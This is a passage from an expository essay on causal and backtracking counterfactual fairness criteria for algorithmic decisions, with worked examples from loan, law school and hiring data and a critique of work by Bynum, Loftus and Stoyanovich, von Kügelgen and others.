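Changing the comparison group made a large difference for loans and for race at law school. It made almost none for gender at law school, which makes sense because sex hardly affects grades or test scores in that model. In the loan data, only the new method identified some of the women. On average, the bank had refused 92% of women similar to them and 99% of men with similar finances, but only 5% of men similar to their counterparts.

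The extra cases follow largely from the causal model. If women in the model would have had higher incomes as men, a bank that lends by income will usually appear to discriminate. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that this can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy. They are concerned with indirect discrimination under EU law, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the decision-maker may still be able to justify it. For that purpose, the result is useful initial evidence that income is not a neutral criterion, though it would be poor evidence that a loan officer had treated women worse than men.

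They also report that the method finds discrimination against people whom counterfactual fairness misses. In the loan data there were 44 such women at k = 15. The bank had approved all of their male counterparts. Refusing any of the women would have violated counterfactual fairness, so all 44 must have received their loans. The method identified them because the bank had refused other women with similar finances. That may reveal a pattern worth investigating, but it is odd to call these 44 women victims of individual discrimination.

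They also tested for discrimination against non-white women in the law school data. Only 8 of these women showed a gap in both the race test and the gender test, whereas 130 showed one when the researchers treated "non-white woman" as a single category. Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that the law should recognize intersectional discrimination, meaning discrimination against people who belong to a particular combination of groups. The results support this less clearly than they seem to, because the race test alone would probably have identified many of the additional women. For those women, the average refusal rates were 93% and 23% in the race test, compared with 96% and 94% in the gender test.

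The method also needs a causal model with gender as a separate variable, so it doesn't satisfy someone who accepts step 3. Alvarez and Ruggieri say there is no true model to discover and the people involved should agree on a model, but a bank facing a lawsuit has little reason to agree.

This method depends little on whether lower pay is an effect of being a woman or part of what being a woman is in that society. People who disagree about this will still choose the same men for comparison if they agree that the applicant's male counterpart would have earned $100,000. The distinction matters when someone wants to divide the difference into a part due to gender itself and a part due to salary.

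## Fairness criteria that leave the protected characteristic unchanged

Someone who believes that lower pay is part of what it means to be a woman, rather than an effect of being one, may still want to know whether a hiring system treats a particular woman fairly. *Counterfactual Fairness Without Modularity* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2023) proposes two ways to find out without imagining her as a man. One is to change how a database represents characteristics that aren't modular, by making them entities with their own records instead of attributes of each person. A racial group would then be something people belong to, like a school, rather than a value in each person's row.

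The other suggestion was to use backtracking counterfactuals. *Backtracking Counterfactual Fairness*, a second workshop paper by the same researchers, phrased the idea as a question to the person: "would changing your predicted outcome place an undue burden on you?" It did not specify what makes a burden undue.

In the full version, published in 2024, Bynum and colleagues turned this question into a family of criteria. In each one, we imagine that the person received a different decision and work out what could explain it, keeping their race, gender or age the same.

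### What a person could change

Bynum and colleagues divide the exogenous variables into mutable ones, M, which a person could change, and immutable ones, N, which they could not. The variable behind a protected characteristic goes into N, along with anything else the modeller considers fixed, such as the circumstances someone grew up in. Their default backtracking conditional, which they call non-informative, is:

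P_B(m*, n* | m, n) = P(m*) if n* = n, and 0 otherwise

In the imagined world, N keeps its actual values and we redraw M from its ordinary distribution, regardless of its actual values. This is a special case of the scopes that de Aguas and Jullum later defined, with M as the scope and ρ = 0. The formula assumes that M and N are independent. Otherwise, we could combine values of M and N that never occur together.

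This conditional is meant to establish which changes are possible before considering how difficult they are. It treats people as able to change their mutable variables by any amount. A modeller who finds this unrealistic can use another conditional, as long as it keeps N fixed.

Like any backtracking method, this one doesn't require modularity. It also doesn't require the protected characteristic to cause anything. Bynum and colleagues use "social category" for any grouping of people, whether or not the members share an attribute. They point out that census data on birthplace, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status are hard to separate because people often define these categories in terms of one another. A modeller who can't tell which causes which could put them all in N.

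### Opportunity

The analyst next chooses an opportunity set, S, which contains the mutable variables that represent a person's opportunity to obtain a decision. In the earlier example of an employer who hires everyone from the majority, but only minority applicants who score above 0, S could contain just the qualification score X. Writing Ŷ for the actual decision and Ŷ* for the imagined one, Bynum and colleagues define four quantities:

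- Individual realised opportunity is s, the value of S that the person actually has.
- Individual counterfactual opportunity is P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a), the distribution of values that S might have had if this person had received decision y*.
- Group realised opportunity is P(S | Ŷ = y, G = g), the distribution of S among members of group g who actually received decision y.
- Group counterfactual opportunity is P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g), the distribution of values that S might have had for members of group g if they had received decision y*.

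They then define two kinds of equality. A predictor satisfies individual equality of counterfactual opportunity for a person if, for every decision y*:

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*)

In other words, whatever would accompany an offer or a rejection for this person would also accompany it in the population as a whole. Group-level equality requires the same of any two groups g and g′:

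P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g′)

An analyst can narrow either comparison by adding conditions. For example, adding Ŷ = y to the right-hand side of the first equation limits the comparison for a rejected applicant to other rejected applicants. Bynum and colleagues call this equality of recourse opportunity.

### The hiring example again

In the hiring example, scores follow a standard normal distribution and half of applicants belong to the majority. A minority applicant who scored −0.5 got the offer when we intervened to change her group to the majority. Now we keep her in the minority and ask what else would be true if she had received an offer.

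A minority applicant can get an offer only if X* is above 0. If we redraw X* from its ordinary distribution and keep only the positive values, their average is √(2/π), or about 0.80. A majority applicant gets an offer with any score, so his X* averages 0. Two thirds of the people with offers belong to the majority, so the average across everyone with an offer is about 0.27.

| | Average X* with an offer | Average X* without an offer |
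|---|---|---|
| Minority applicant | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Majority applicant | 0 | undefined |
| Whole population | 0.27 | −0.80 |

Minority applicants need better qualifications to get the same offer, so the rule fails both equality criteria. This is the right result, and we didn't have to decide what the applicant would be like as a member of the majority.

One entry is undefined because this employer never rejects a majority applicant. The criteria require equality for every decision, but there is no distribution for rejected majority applicants to compare with the one for rejected minority applicants. An auditor should treat the undefined entry as a warning sign, since only minority applicants can be rejected.

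The numbers in the table are also the average scores of the people whom this employer actually hires and rejects. The two always match under the non-informative conditional when immutable characteristics define the groups. If we keep everyone's race and redraw everything mutable from its ordinary distribution, we get a new group with the same statistics as the real one. Group counterfactual opportunity then equals group realised opportunity for the same decision. If S contains only observed variables, an auditor can therefore check group-level equality from ordinary records of scores, groups and decisions, without a causal model.

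The calculation did not use the applicant's own score of −0.5 either. Every minority applicant has the same counterfactual opportunity, whether they scored −3 or −0.01, because race is the only immutable fact in the model.

Her score matters if we use a backtracking conditional that favours small changes. Bynum and colleagues do this in their illustration of the example, drawing X* from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the person's actual score. As in the example with unequal schools, the minority applicant then has a 31% chance of an offer, and her X* averages 0.64 when she gets one. A majority applicant with the same score always gets an offer, and his X* averages −0.5.

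But this conditional doesn't work with individual equality as defined above. Suppose the employer tossed a coin for every applicant. Her X* would have mean −0.5 and variance 1, whether or not she got the offer, while the population's X* would have mean 0 and variance 2, so the coin toss would fail individual equality for her and for everyone else. We would have to compare her with people who have the same score, which the definition allows as a variant.

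A more serious gap is that neither kind of equality accounts for how likely each decision is. An employer could ignore qualifications and draw lots, giving offers to 90% of majority applicants and 10% of minority applicants. Within each group, people with offers would have the same distribution of scores as people without them. If S contains only the score and we redraw the lots in the imagined world, the employer satisfies both equality criteria. Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity would both detect this discrimination. An auditor who uses the backtracking criteria should therefore also compare the probability of an offer, P(Ŷ* = 1), across groups.

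### Effort

The remaining criteria concern how much would have to change. For a cost function L chosen by the analyst, the effort required of an individual is:

L(s, P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a))

This compares what the person has now with what they might have had under the other decision. For a group, the effort is:

GCE(g) = L(P(S | Ŷ = y, G = g), P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, G = g))

We compare the group members who received y with what they might have been like if they had received y*. A predictor satisfies group-level equality of effort if GCE(g) = GCE(g′) for all groups g and g′.

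Bynum and colleagues don't define an equivalent for individuals, because they think the right baseline depends on the problem. They also count changes in both directions, so they measure how much effort a successful applicant would need to be rejected. An analyst who cares only about turning rejections into offers can choose a cost function that ignores changes in the other direction.

The word "required" is misleading. If L is the average absolute difference between s and S*, the minority applicant's effort under the non-informative conditional is 0.5 + 0.80 = 1.30, although any improvement of more than 0.5 would get her the job. Someone who scored −0.01 has an effort of 0.81 but needs to improve by just over 0.01. If the employer decided by tossing a coin, the first applicant's effort would still be 0.90, though she wouldn't have to change anything. With this choice of L, the formula measures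 how much her score would differ, on average, in worlds where she got the offer, which may be far more than the smallest change that would get it.

### The sampling algorithm

To calculate these quantities, Bynum and colleagues generate many pairs of actual and imagined people. They start with a causal model, a backtracking conditional and n observed people, and choose a number of rounds, n*:

1. Infer each person's exogenous variables U from the observed data.
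2. For each person, draw one set of imagined exogenous variables U* from the backtracking conditional.
3. Run the unchanged equations on each U* to get the imagined features and decision.
4. Save each actual person together with their imagined version, and repeat from step 2 until there have been n* rounds.

The result is a table with n × n* rows. To find what would accompany an offer for a particular applicant, we select her rows in which the imagined decision is an offer. The distribution of S* in those rows is her counterfactual opportunity.

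The algorithm draws imagined worlds without regard to the question, so most of them may be useless. With 500 applicants and 1,000 rounds, it produces 500,000 rows. Under the conditional that favours small changes, about 309 of the minority applicant's 1,000 rows contain an offer, compared with only about one for someone who scored −3. If we supposed ten independent events, each with 10% probability, we would expect to keep one row in ten billion. We also can't suppose an exact value for an imagined continuous variable, such as X* = 0.7, because practically no row will match it.

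Bynum and colleagues call the approach "by nature not scalable", but it suits their experiments, where the supposed value is a decision with only two options. Kladny and colleagues' deep backtracking method avoids the waste by searching only among starting conditions that produce the supposed values.

### Simulated job applicants

The first experiment simulates hiring with age group A as the protected characteristic. Z₁ represents immutable circumstances related to age and has a mean of 0 in one age group and 0.5 in the other. Z₂ represents mutable factors unrelated to age, with mean 0. Two qualifications, X₁ and X₂, contribute to success in the job, Y. There are two scenarios, and every variable below also has random noise with variance 1:

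| | Balanced qualifications | Unbalanced qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Z₂ | 2Z₁ + Z₂ |
| X₂ | 3Z₂ | 3Z₂ |
| Y | X₁ + X₂ + 2Z₁ + Z₂ − 1 | X₁ + X₂ + 2Z₁ + Z₂ − 2 |

In the unbalanced scenario, age-related circumstances also affect X₁, perhaps because one age group had better access to training. The researchers generated 500 applicants for each scenario and fitted linear regressions to predict success from various subsets of the variables, always excluding age. They counted a prediction above 0 as favourable. They used X₁, X₂ and Z₂ as the opportunity set and applied the non-informative conditional.

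They measured inequality with a form of maximum mean discrepancy based on energy distance. It compares the average distance between points in different samples with the average distance between points within each sample, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical.

In the balanced scenario, every model that used only mutable variables satisfied individual equality. People with worse circumstances would need better qualifications under a model that used Z₁. In the unbalanced scenario, no model satisfied individual equality, and Bynum and colleagues emphasise that even a random predictor would not satisfy it.

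The reported distances compare each applicant with the other age group, whereas the definition of individual equality compares each applicant with the whole population. The two comparisons agree if every applicant matches perfectly, but otherwise the gaps differ in size. In the earlier hiring example, the minority and majority averages are 0.80 apart. The minority average is 0.53 from the population average, while the majority average is closer, at 0.27, because most people with offers belong to the majority. The reported distances therefore show which models fail, but they don't measure how far each applicant is from the population.

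The researchers also measured effort, using the same discrepancy as the cost function. The effort required of individuals varied widely and was generally higher in the unbalanced scenario, whereas the effort for groups was often higher in the balanced one. In both scenarios, changing an outcome was typically harder for the age group with the lower average Z₁.

Individual and group results can support opposite conclusions because the group measure compares two distributions, regardless of who has which value. When a coin toss decides who succeeds, rejected and successful applicants have the same distribution of qualifications, so the group's effort is zero. But an individual's effort is still positive, as in the calculation above.

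### Law students

The second experiment uses a random sample of 5,000 students from the law school data described earlier, with race reduced to majority or minority and first-year grades to high or low. Race and sex stay fixed, and U_L and U_G are the exogenous variables behind a student's LSAT score L and grade-point average. The researchers tested four predictors with two opportunity sets:

| Predictor | S = {U_L, U_G} | S = {L, U_L, U_G} |
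|---|---|---|
| Random | satisfies individual equality | fails |
| Full (all variables) | fails | fails |
| Unaware (LSAT and GPA only) | fails | fails |
| Counterfactually fair (residuals of LSAT and GPA) | satisfies individual equality | fails |

As before, they compared each student with the other racial group. A predictor built to satisfy an interventional criterion can therefore also satisfy a backtracking one, but adding the LSAT score to the opportunity set reverses the result.

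We can see why in the earlier model with unequal schools, where X = 0.8A + U_X. Here are the averages that would accompany an offer, with the minority's first and the majority's second:

| Hiring rule | Average X* | Average U_X* |
|---|---|---|
| Hire if X > 0 | 0.80 and 1.17 | 0.80 and 0.37 |
| Hire if U_X > 0 | 0.80 and 1.60 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Toss a coin | 0 and 0.80 | 0 and 0 |

The second and third rules satisfy both equality criteria if S is U_X, but all three rules fail if S is X, because the majority attends better schools, which raise its scores whatever the employer does.

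Bynum and colleagues treat the choice of S as a moral judgement, and say we should leave a qualification out of S if we think an imbalance in it is acceptable. But the first rule in the table fails even when we leave X out. Majority applicants can get the offer with a lower U_X, because their schools provide the rest. In the simulation, too, leaving X₁ out of S lets a model satisfy individual equality, but only if it doesn't use X₁ or Z₁. An employer who hears that an imbalance in X₁ is acceptable would probably expect to be allowed to use it.

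### What a failing random predictor means

A random predictor's decisions are independent of everything about the applicants. Supposing a different decision therefore tells us nothing about S*, and for someone with immutable characteristics n we get:

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, n) = P(S* | n)

The predictor has dropped out of the right-hand side. Whether it satisfies the criterion depends only on how S is distributed among applicants.

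Bynum and colleagues conclude that to achieve fairness in such cases, we would have to change the process that produced the imbalance. If older applicants lacked access to training, for example, someone would have to provide it. This conclusion is useful to a government deciding where to spend money, because an audit of the hiring system alone might find nothing wrong and leave the unequal access to training in place.

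A critic can reply that the criterion no longer tests the algorithm. An employer who replaces a biased system with a coin toss removes every way the system could discriminate but still fails the criterion, so a regulator could not use the failure to judge whether the employer had treated people unfairly. The critic's reading seems right for a claim against an employer. The paper's reading suits a question about society, but anyone asking it could compare the groups' qualifications directly.

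The simulation also doesn't isolate inequality between age groups, because part of the failure comes from individual differences unrelated to age. In the unbalanced scenario, X₁ averages one point higher in one age group, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 within each group. The calculation holds each applicant's Z₁ fixed, so their imagined X₁ varies around a personal average of 2Z₁ with a standard deviation of only about 1.4. Under a random predictor, no applicant's distribution could match a whole group's, even if circumstances were distributed identically in both age groups.

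Equality is sometimes possible even when the groups differ in qualifications. Suppose 30% of minority applicants and 60% of majority applicants have a license, and S records whether an applicant has one. If an employer hires all applicants with a license and no others, everyone with an offer has a license and everyone without an offer lacks one. Both equality criteria hold, although the employer hires minority applicants at half the rate of majority applicants. If the employer decides by coin toss instead, 30% of minority applicants with offers have a license, compared with 60% of majority applicants with offers, and both criteria fail.

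Counterfactual fairness gives the opposite answers if group membership affects who gets a license. The coin toss satisfies it because changing someone's group never changes their chance of an offer. The license rule violates it because some minority applicants would have had a license, and so an offer, if they had belonged to the majority.

### Fair recourse

An earlier paper, *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020), also measures fairness by what people would have to do to change a decision, but it uses interventions. It defines the cost of recourse as the lowest cost of any intervention on a person's changeable features that would reverse the decision, taking into account the intervention's effects on other features. Its group criterion requires the average cost for rejected people to be the same in every group. Its individual criterion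 requires a person's cost to equal that of their counterfactual twin, the same person under an intervention on the protected characteristic.

They show with a credit card example that fair predictions don't guarantee fair recourse. Income relative to the approval threshold is X = (2 − A)U_X, where U_X is standard normal, and the lender approves everyone with X > 0. Changing A never changes whether X is positive, so the decisions are counterfactually fair. But incomes are twice as spread out when A = 0, so rejected people in that group fall short by 1.60 on average, compared with 0.80 in the other group. Someone with A = 0 and X = −1 has to raise her income by 1, while her counterfactual twin with A = 1 has X = −0.5 and has to raise hers by only 0.5.

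The group criterion already leaves everyone's race and gender unchanged. It intervenes on features such as income and then compares real members of different groups. Someone who objects only to intervening on race can therefore use it without adopting backtracking, though they must still assume the features they intervene on are modular. Bynum and colleagues contribute mainly at the individual level, where earlier criteria relied on the twin.

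The two approaches also measure cost differently. The minority applicant who scored −0.5 has a recourse cost of just over 0.5, but her effort in the earlier calculation was 1.30. The recourse cost is more useful to her as advice because it measures the least she would have to do.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that recourse is individually fair if the classifier uses only features that the protected characteristic does not affect, provided that a person and their counterfactual twin have the same available actions at the same costs. That condition can fail, for example if a law keeps one group out of certain jobs. In three simulated datasets with linear decision rules, restricting the features reduced accuracy from 86–90% to 65–68%. Adding the true exogenous variables behind the excluded features restored the accuracy and kept recourse individually fair, but in practice an analyst would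 have to infer those variables using untestable assumptions.

They also examined 80 people from the Adult census data for whom a classifier had predicted low incomes. The largest gap in recourse cost was for a woman aged 38 or over who was not from the US, had finished high school and worked 25 hours a week without pay. Her lowest-cost recourse was to work 92 hours a week (67.0). Her twin, a US man in the same age group, could get a professional degree and a private-sector job (5.5).

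She and her twin get very different types of advice, but the size of the gap between their costs depends on the units. Her cost of 67 is exactly the increase in her weekly hours, while her twin's cost reflects a few steps on a scale of education levels. So the measure appears to count one more hour of work a week about the same as one more level of education.

In the credit card example, von Kügelgen and colleagues also recommend changing society instead of the classifier. Only a lender who approved everyone or no one could equalise recourse perfectly. They consider a subsidy of 1.5 for everyone in the more spread-out group with U_X below −0.75. The lender's decisions stay the same, but by the formula above, the gap between the groups' average shortfalls falls from 0.80 to about 0.12. The subsidy addresses a gap in what the lender requires of people. If the lender ignored income, this gap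 would not exist, but the backtracking criteria could still fail because incomes differ.

*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) objects to defining effort as recourse. Individual fairness is often taken to mean that similar people should get the same decision. If we measure similarity by how much effort recourse would take, we can compare two people only if they got the same decision, so every pair we can compare passes automatically. The paper describes the twin criterion as closer to procedural fairness, the idea that a protected characteristic shouldn't affect the quantity in question. Bynum and colleagues' measure partly avoids the objection because it assigns an effort to people with either decision.

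Recent work still uses twins. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) defines individual effort parity as every rejected applicant needing the same minimum effort as their twin with a different protected characteristic. The twin provides a definite standard of comparison for each applicant, whereas the backtracking definition of individual effort leaves the analyst to choose one.

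## What the backtracking criteria still assume

The backtracking criteria don't require anyone to work out what a woman would have earned as a man, or how a minority applicant would have scored as a member of the majority. Bynum and colleagues present this as a way to reason about discrimination without "demographic interventions". But the analyst still has to choose a backtracking conditional, decide which facts about a person could have been different, and have a causal model that includes race. These choices bring back some of the problems with race.

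### How far the starting conditions may move

In the hiring example, the minority applicant scored −0.5 and needs a score above 0. Suppose we draw her imagined score from a normal distribution centred on −0.5. We measure her effort as the average distance between her actual score and the imagined scores that get her an offer. We still have to choose the standard deviation, which represents how readily scores change:

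| Standard deviation | Chance of an offer | Measured effort | Effort ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.59 | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.76 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 31% | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.93 | 0.96 |

Her measured effort more than triples, although the applicant and the employer are the same in every row. It is also lower when the standard deviation is small, even though a small standard deviation describes someone whose score hardly ever changes, and we might expect an offer to take her more effort. This happens because we keep only the imagined worlds in which she succeeds, and if scores rarely move far, nearly all of those worlds are just above the cut-off.

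Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the last column, makes effort rise as change becomes harder. Bynum and colleagues would allow this, because they let the analyst choose the cost function and want to separate which changes are possible from how difficult they are. The analyst then has to defend two choices instead of one.

These choices can reverse a comparison between two people. Suppose a majority applicant for a different job falls 0.75 short on an interview score. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, his effort is 1.33 and hers is 1.14. If interview scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, his effort drops to 0.82, which is below hers, so she seems to bear the heavier burden.

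Data generally can't determine which conditional is right, because they don't show how to pair actual starting conditions with imagined ones. When no single conditional is clearly right, de Aguas and Jullum suggest reporting results for a range of them as a sensitivity analysis. Liu and colleagues did this for two small models. A hundredfold increase in the parameter that controls the width of a Gaussian conditional reduced the distance between actual and imagined starting conditions from 2.57 to 0.15 in one model and from 2.21 to 0.07 in the other. The spread of the outcomes followed different trends in the two models, so an auditor can't correct for the width with a simple rule.

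Some verdicts depend much less on the choice of conditional than these numbers do. In the hiring example, a minority applicant with an offer always has an imagined score above 0, while a majority applicant can get an offer with a lower one. The employer therefore fails the equality criteria under every conditional that gives majority applicants some chance of scoring below 0. An auditor could confidently report the failure without saying how large it is.

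Defenders of backtracking can also fairly point out that data usually don't determine counterfactual fairness either, which is why Rho and colleagues calculate bounds. But the bounds on backtracking quantities can be much less informative. When de Aguas and Jullum discarded the pairing between actual and imagined conditions, most of their bounds ran from 0 to 100%.

A regulator could at least prevent manipulation by fixing the conditional before anyone sees an applicant's file, which is consistent with von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition.

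### Who decides what a person could change

The division into mutable and immutable variables can decide whether an employer passes. Suppose an employer hires everyone for whom F + E is above 0, where F is the support an applicant's family gave them at school and E is how much they studied. Both follow standard normal distributions and are independent. The opportunity set contains only E. The table shows the average amount of study that would accompany an offer for two applicants:

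| How we classify family support | Applicant with F = −1 | Applicant with F = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | 1.53 | 0.29 |
| Mutable | 0.56 | 0.56 |

If family support is immutable, the applicant who had little of it would have had to study much more, and the employer fails individual equality. If it is mutable, the non-informative conditional redraws it for both applicants, ignoring how much they actually had, and the employer passes. An employer could therefore pass just by persuading the auditor that people can change how much their families support them.

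"Immutable" also has to cover some characteristics that people can change. People can convert to another religion, but Title VII still protects religion, and we would hold an applicant's religion fixed because nobody should have to convert to get a job. So a modeller who calls something mutable is partly judging what we may reasonably expect of people. Bynum and colleagues left this question of "undue burden" open in their earlier workshop paper.

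Stating this judgement openly is an advantage, because an applicant who can't follow the equations can still object to a list that describes family support as changeable. Path-specific fairness has the same advantage, since it also requires someone to list the causal paths they consider fair.

The list may also be less informative than it looks. In the law school experiment, the exogenous variable behind the LSAT score represents everything that affects the score except race and sex, which includes study but also family money, illness and luck on the day. The criteria treat this whole mixture as mutable. The modeller would need data on each factor to judge them separately.

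*Effort-aware Fairness* objects more generally that effort should depend on a person's own history, not on the model that judges them. If the employer lowered its cut-off, our applicant's measured effort would fall, even though she had studied as much as before. Bynum and colleagues deliberately let effort depend on the model because they want to measure the effort a decision requires of people, not the effort people have already made. Someone who thinks fairness means rewarding past effort needs a different measure.

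### Whether schooling can vary while race stays fixed

Some social constructionists hold that schooling and neighbourhood partly make up a person's race. If they are right, changing someone's schooling may change their race, so we may not be able to hold race fixed while we vary schooling.

Suppose a society counts people as members of the minority if they have at least two of three features: minority ancestry, a home in a minority neighbourhood and an education at a minority school. A woman with all three would still belong to the minority if she had gone to a non-minority school. If a second woman has minority ancestry and schooling but lives elsewhere, we can't hold her race fixed and imagine her at a non-minority school unless we also move her to a minority neighbourhood. The two women would therefore have different counterfactual opportunities purely because of how their society defines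 race.

The problem also affects how we redraw schooling. Suppose 10% of the minority and 60% of the majority go to well-funded schools, and the groups are the same size. If we list schooling as a mutable exogenous variable and redraw it from the whole population, a minority applicant has a 35% chance of a well-funded school. But if worse access to these schools is part of what it means to belong to the minority, this applicant no longer occupies the same social position. We could get the realistic 10% by giving schooling its own equation with an arrow from race, but constructionists would object that this makes schooling an effect of race when it is part of what race is.

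Bynum and colleagues faced a version of this problem before they turned to backtracking. In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) call a feature constitutive if it helps define a social category. Their example of a possible constitutive pair is racial category and socioeconomic history. Two such features define each other simultaneously, so neither can come first and cause the other. The paper therefore allows at most one constitutive feature in a causal model.

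The 2024 criteria don't repeat this restriction. Backtracking removes one reason for it, because it involves no intervention on either feature. But a structural causal model still needs equations that determine its variables in some order, and two features that define each other have no such order.

The best reply is that people of the same race already differ in these respects. Black people who graduate from mostly white universities are still Black. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from U.S. census data. The median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in areas with medium deprivation and $18,800 in the most deprived.

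To backtrack, we often need to imagine only that an applicant resembles some other real member of her group, which is much easier to make sense of than imagining her in a different group. This also fits Mossé and colleagues' point that a feature can contribute to someone's race without being enough to change it. So the objection is weaker against backtracking than against intervening on race, but it still shows that a modeller can't escape the dispute about constitution just by giving up interventions.

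A modeller who accepts the constructionist view could hold schooling and neighbourhood fixed along with race. As with family support, the criteria would then show how much more an applicant from a poor school had to study to get the same offer. However, schooling could no longer belong to the opportunity set, so the modeller could count the extra study as a burden but not the worse school.

### What an arrow from race means

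In their simulation of job applicants, Bynum and colleagues draw an arrow from age group to personal circumstances. They add in a footnote that the arrow is "not viewed as a causal effect" and is a convenient way to make the two variables depend on each other. The results are the same whether or not the arrow is causal, because nobody intervenes on age. This fits backtracking, whose answers depend only on the model's reduced form. If we read an arrow from race in the same way, it means only that the variable it points to is distributed differently across racial groups.

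Counterfactual fairness depends on the correlation between a person's potential scores under different races, which nobody can measure. Reading the arrow this way avoids this problem, because we never change the person's race and need only the score they would have under their actual race.

However, a similar problem returns when we compare groups. Suppose minority scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and majority scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. An employer hires anyone who scores more than one standard deviation above their own group's average. If we measure scores in the opportunity set in standard deviations above the group's average, the people hired average 1.53 in both groups, and the employer passes. If we measure them in points above the group's average, the people hired average 1.53 in the minority and 3.05 in the majority, and the employer fails. To choose between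 these scales, we have to decide what counts as the same achievement in both groups, and we can't determine that from an arrow that only represents a difference between them.

Tang and colleagues object to these arrows for a different reason. In many fairness models, an arrow from race to education stands for conditions such as neighbourhood wealth or access to institutions. An analyst who intervenes on race changes race instead of those conditions. Backtracking avoids this because it does not change race. But if the model represents school funding only through the arrow, an audit may show that minority applicants have to study more but not that funding is the reason. A modeller can fix this by giving school funding its own variable, with either kind of counterfactual.

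If the arrow isn't causal, we also can't use it to say that race led to a decision. This matters most for an arrow directly from race to the employer's decision, because a discrimination claim is about that arrow.

### Which questions each method can answer

The but-for test in *Bostock* changes the protected characteristic, so a calculation that holds it fixed can't replace the test when a worker claims disparate treatment. Intervening on the employer's belief about her race, or on the name on her application, comes closest to the legal question. A lawyer might still want to show that minority applicants needed higher scores to get offers. But under the non-informative conditional, the group averages match those in the employer's records, and a court would probably find the records easier to follow.

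An auditor can often test software just by changing its inputs. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that neutralises features that could stand in for protected characteristics, then measures how much an applicant's score changes. The auditor needs only query access to the system, not a causal model or a measure of how similar two applicants are. The audit shows only whether the system's own use of those features changed a particular decision. It can't show that a school's low funding had already reduced the applicant's score. Someone also has to choose which features to neutralise, and this is difficult for a feature like a degree from a historically Black university.

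A rejected applicant may have several reasons for wanting an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. In its example, an applicant is told that one more internship would have got them an interview. Backtracking might trace that internship to richer parents, who could have paid the applicant's rent during unpaid work. This may explain well why the applicant lacked the internship, but it is useless as advice.

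To advise the applicant, we should intervene on the internship and work out what would follow. Von Kügelgen and colleagues agree that recourse calls for interventions when someone will change a feature from outside. The internship doesn't help the applicant much in contesting the decision either, because that requires knowing whether the employer broke its own rules or relied on something it should have ignored.

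Backtracking is more useful for comparing what a decision requires of different groups. The equality criteria can show that two groups reach the same decision with very different qualifications, as in the hiring example. The interventional cost of recourse seems better for comparing the burdens on rejected people in different groups, because it also leaves everyone's race unchanged and doesn't depend on a backtracking conditional.

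### Changing circumstances instead of race

Researchers can also avoid intervening on race by asking what would happen if someone changed people's circumstances. In a method they call impact remediation, Bynum and colleagues (2021) use social categories only to divide people into groups. They then measure a gap between the groups and look for the intervention that would reduce it most.

In their example, an employer sees that fewer women than men apply for a job, and it can afford a booth at one of two university career fairs. Students at either university may attend both fairs, so a booth at one also affects applications from the other. Combining the two universities gives these application rates:

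| Booth | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 16.0% | 8.1 points |
| First university | 15.7% | 24.0% | 8.3 points |
| Second university | 15.0% | 21.0% | 6.0 points |

The method picks the second university because a booth there gives the smallest gap, but both women and men would apply at higher rates with a booth at the first. The optional "do no harm" constraint that Bynum and colleagues suggest wouldn't rule out the second university, because it compares each group's application rate with what it would be without a booth. An employer who cares about women's opportunities as well as the gap would need a different objective.

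Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Counterfactuals for the Future*, use counterfactuals to predict what will happen to the same people next year. They infer each person's exogenous variables from this year's results and assume that these stay fairly stable. In one example there are four people, and a person's outcome is X + Z + U, where X is their group, Z is 1 if they receive help, and U is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Let's suppose the help is tutoring and there are only two places:

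| Person | Group X | Outcome now | If we tutor group 0 | If we tutor the lowest scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

People in group 0 score one point lower on average in the wider population, so a general rule for reducing inequality would tutor group 0. Among these four people, that rule increases inequality, whereas tutoring the two lowest scorers makes all four outcomes equal. If X were race, tutoring the lowest scorers would mean giving help based on observed results rather than race.

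This depends on U staying the same. If U were completely redrawn next year, we could learn nothing from this year's scores about who would need help beyond what we could predict from their group, and tutoring group 0 would equalise everyone's expected outcome.

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2023) conclude in their lecture slides, *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality + Counterfactuals for the Future*, that we don't need to resolve the philosophical debate to tackle existing disparities. This is right for someone deciding where to send tutors or recruiters, but it doesn't help a court decide whether an employer rejected someone because of race.

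Tang, Kasirzadeh and colleagues want researchers to measure social determinants. These are conditions that social forces help to shape and that people share because of where they live or which institutions they belong to. An area's school funding per pupil is a social determinant, but its zip code is not, because a zip code is only an administrative label.

A proposed test called Social Determinant Parity compares predicted outcomes between more and less deprived areas. It could reveal disadvantages that people of different races share, which comparisons between racial groups would miss. But it can't replace those comparisons. If the minority and majority were spread evenly across a town, an employer who rejected every minority applicant could still hire the same share of people from each area and pass the test.

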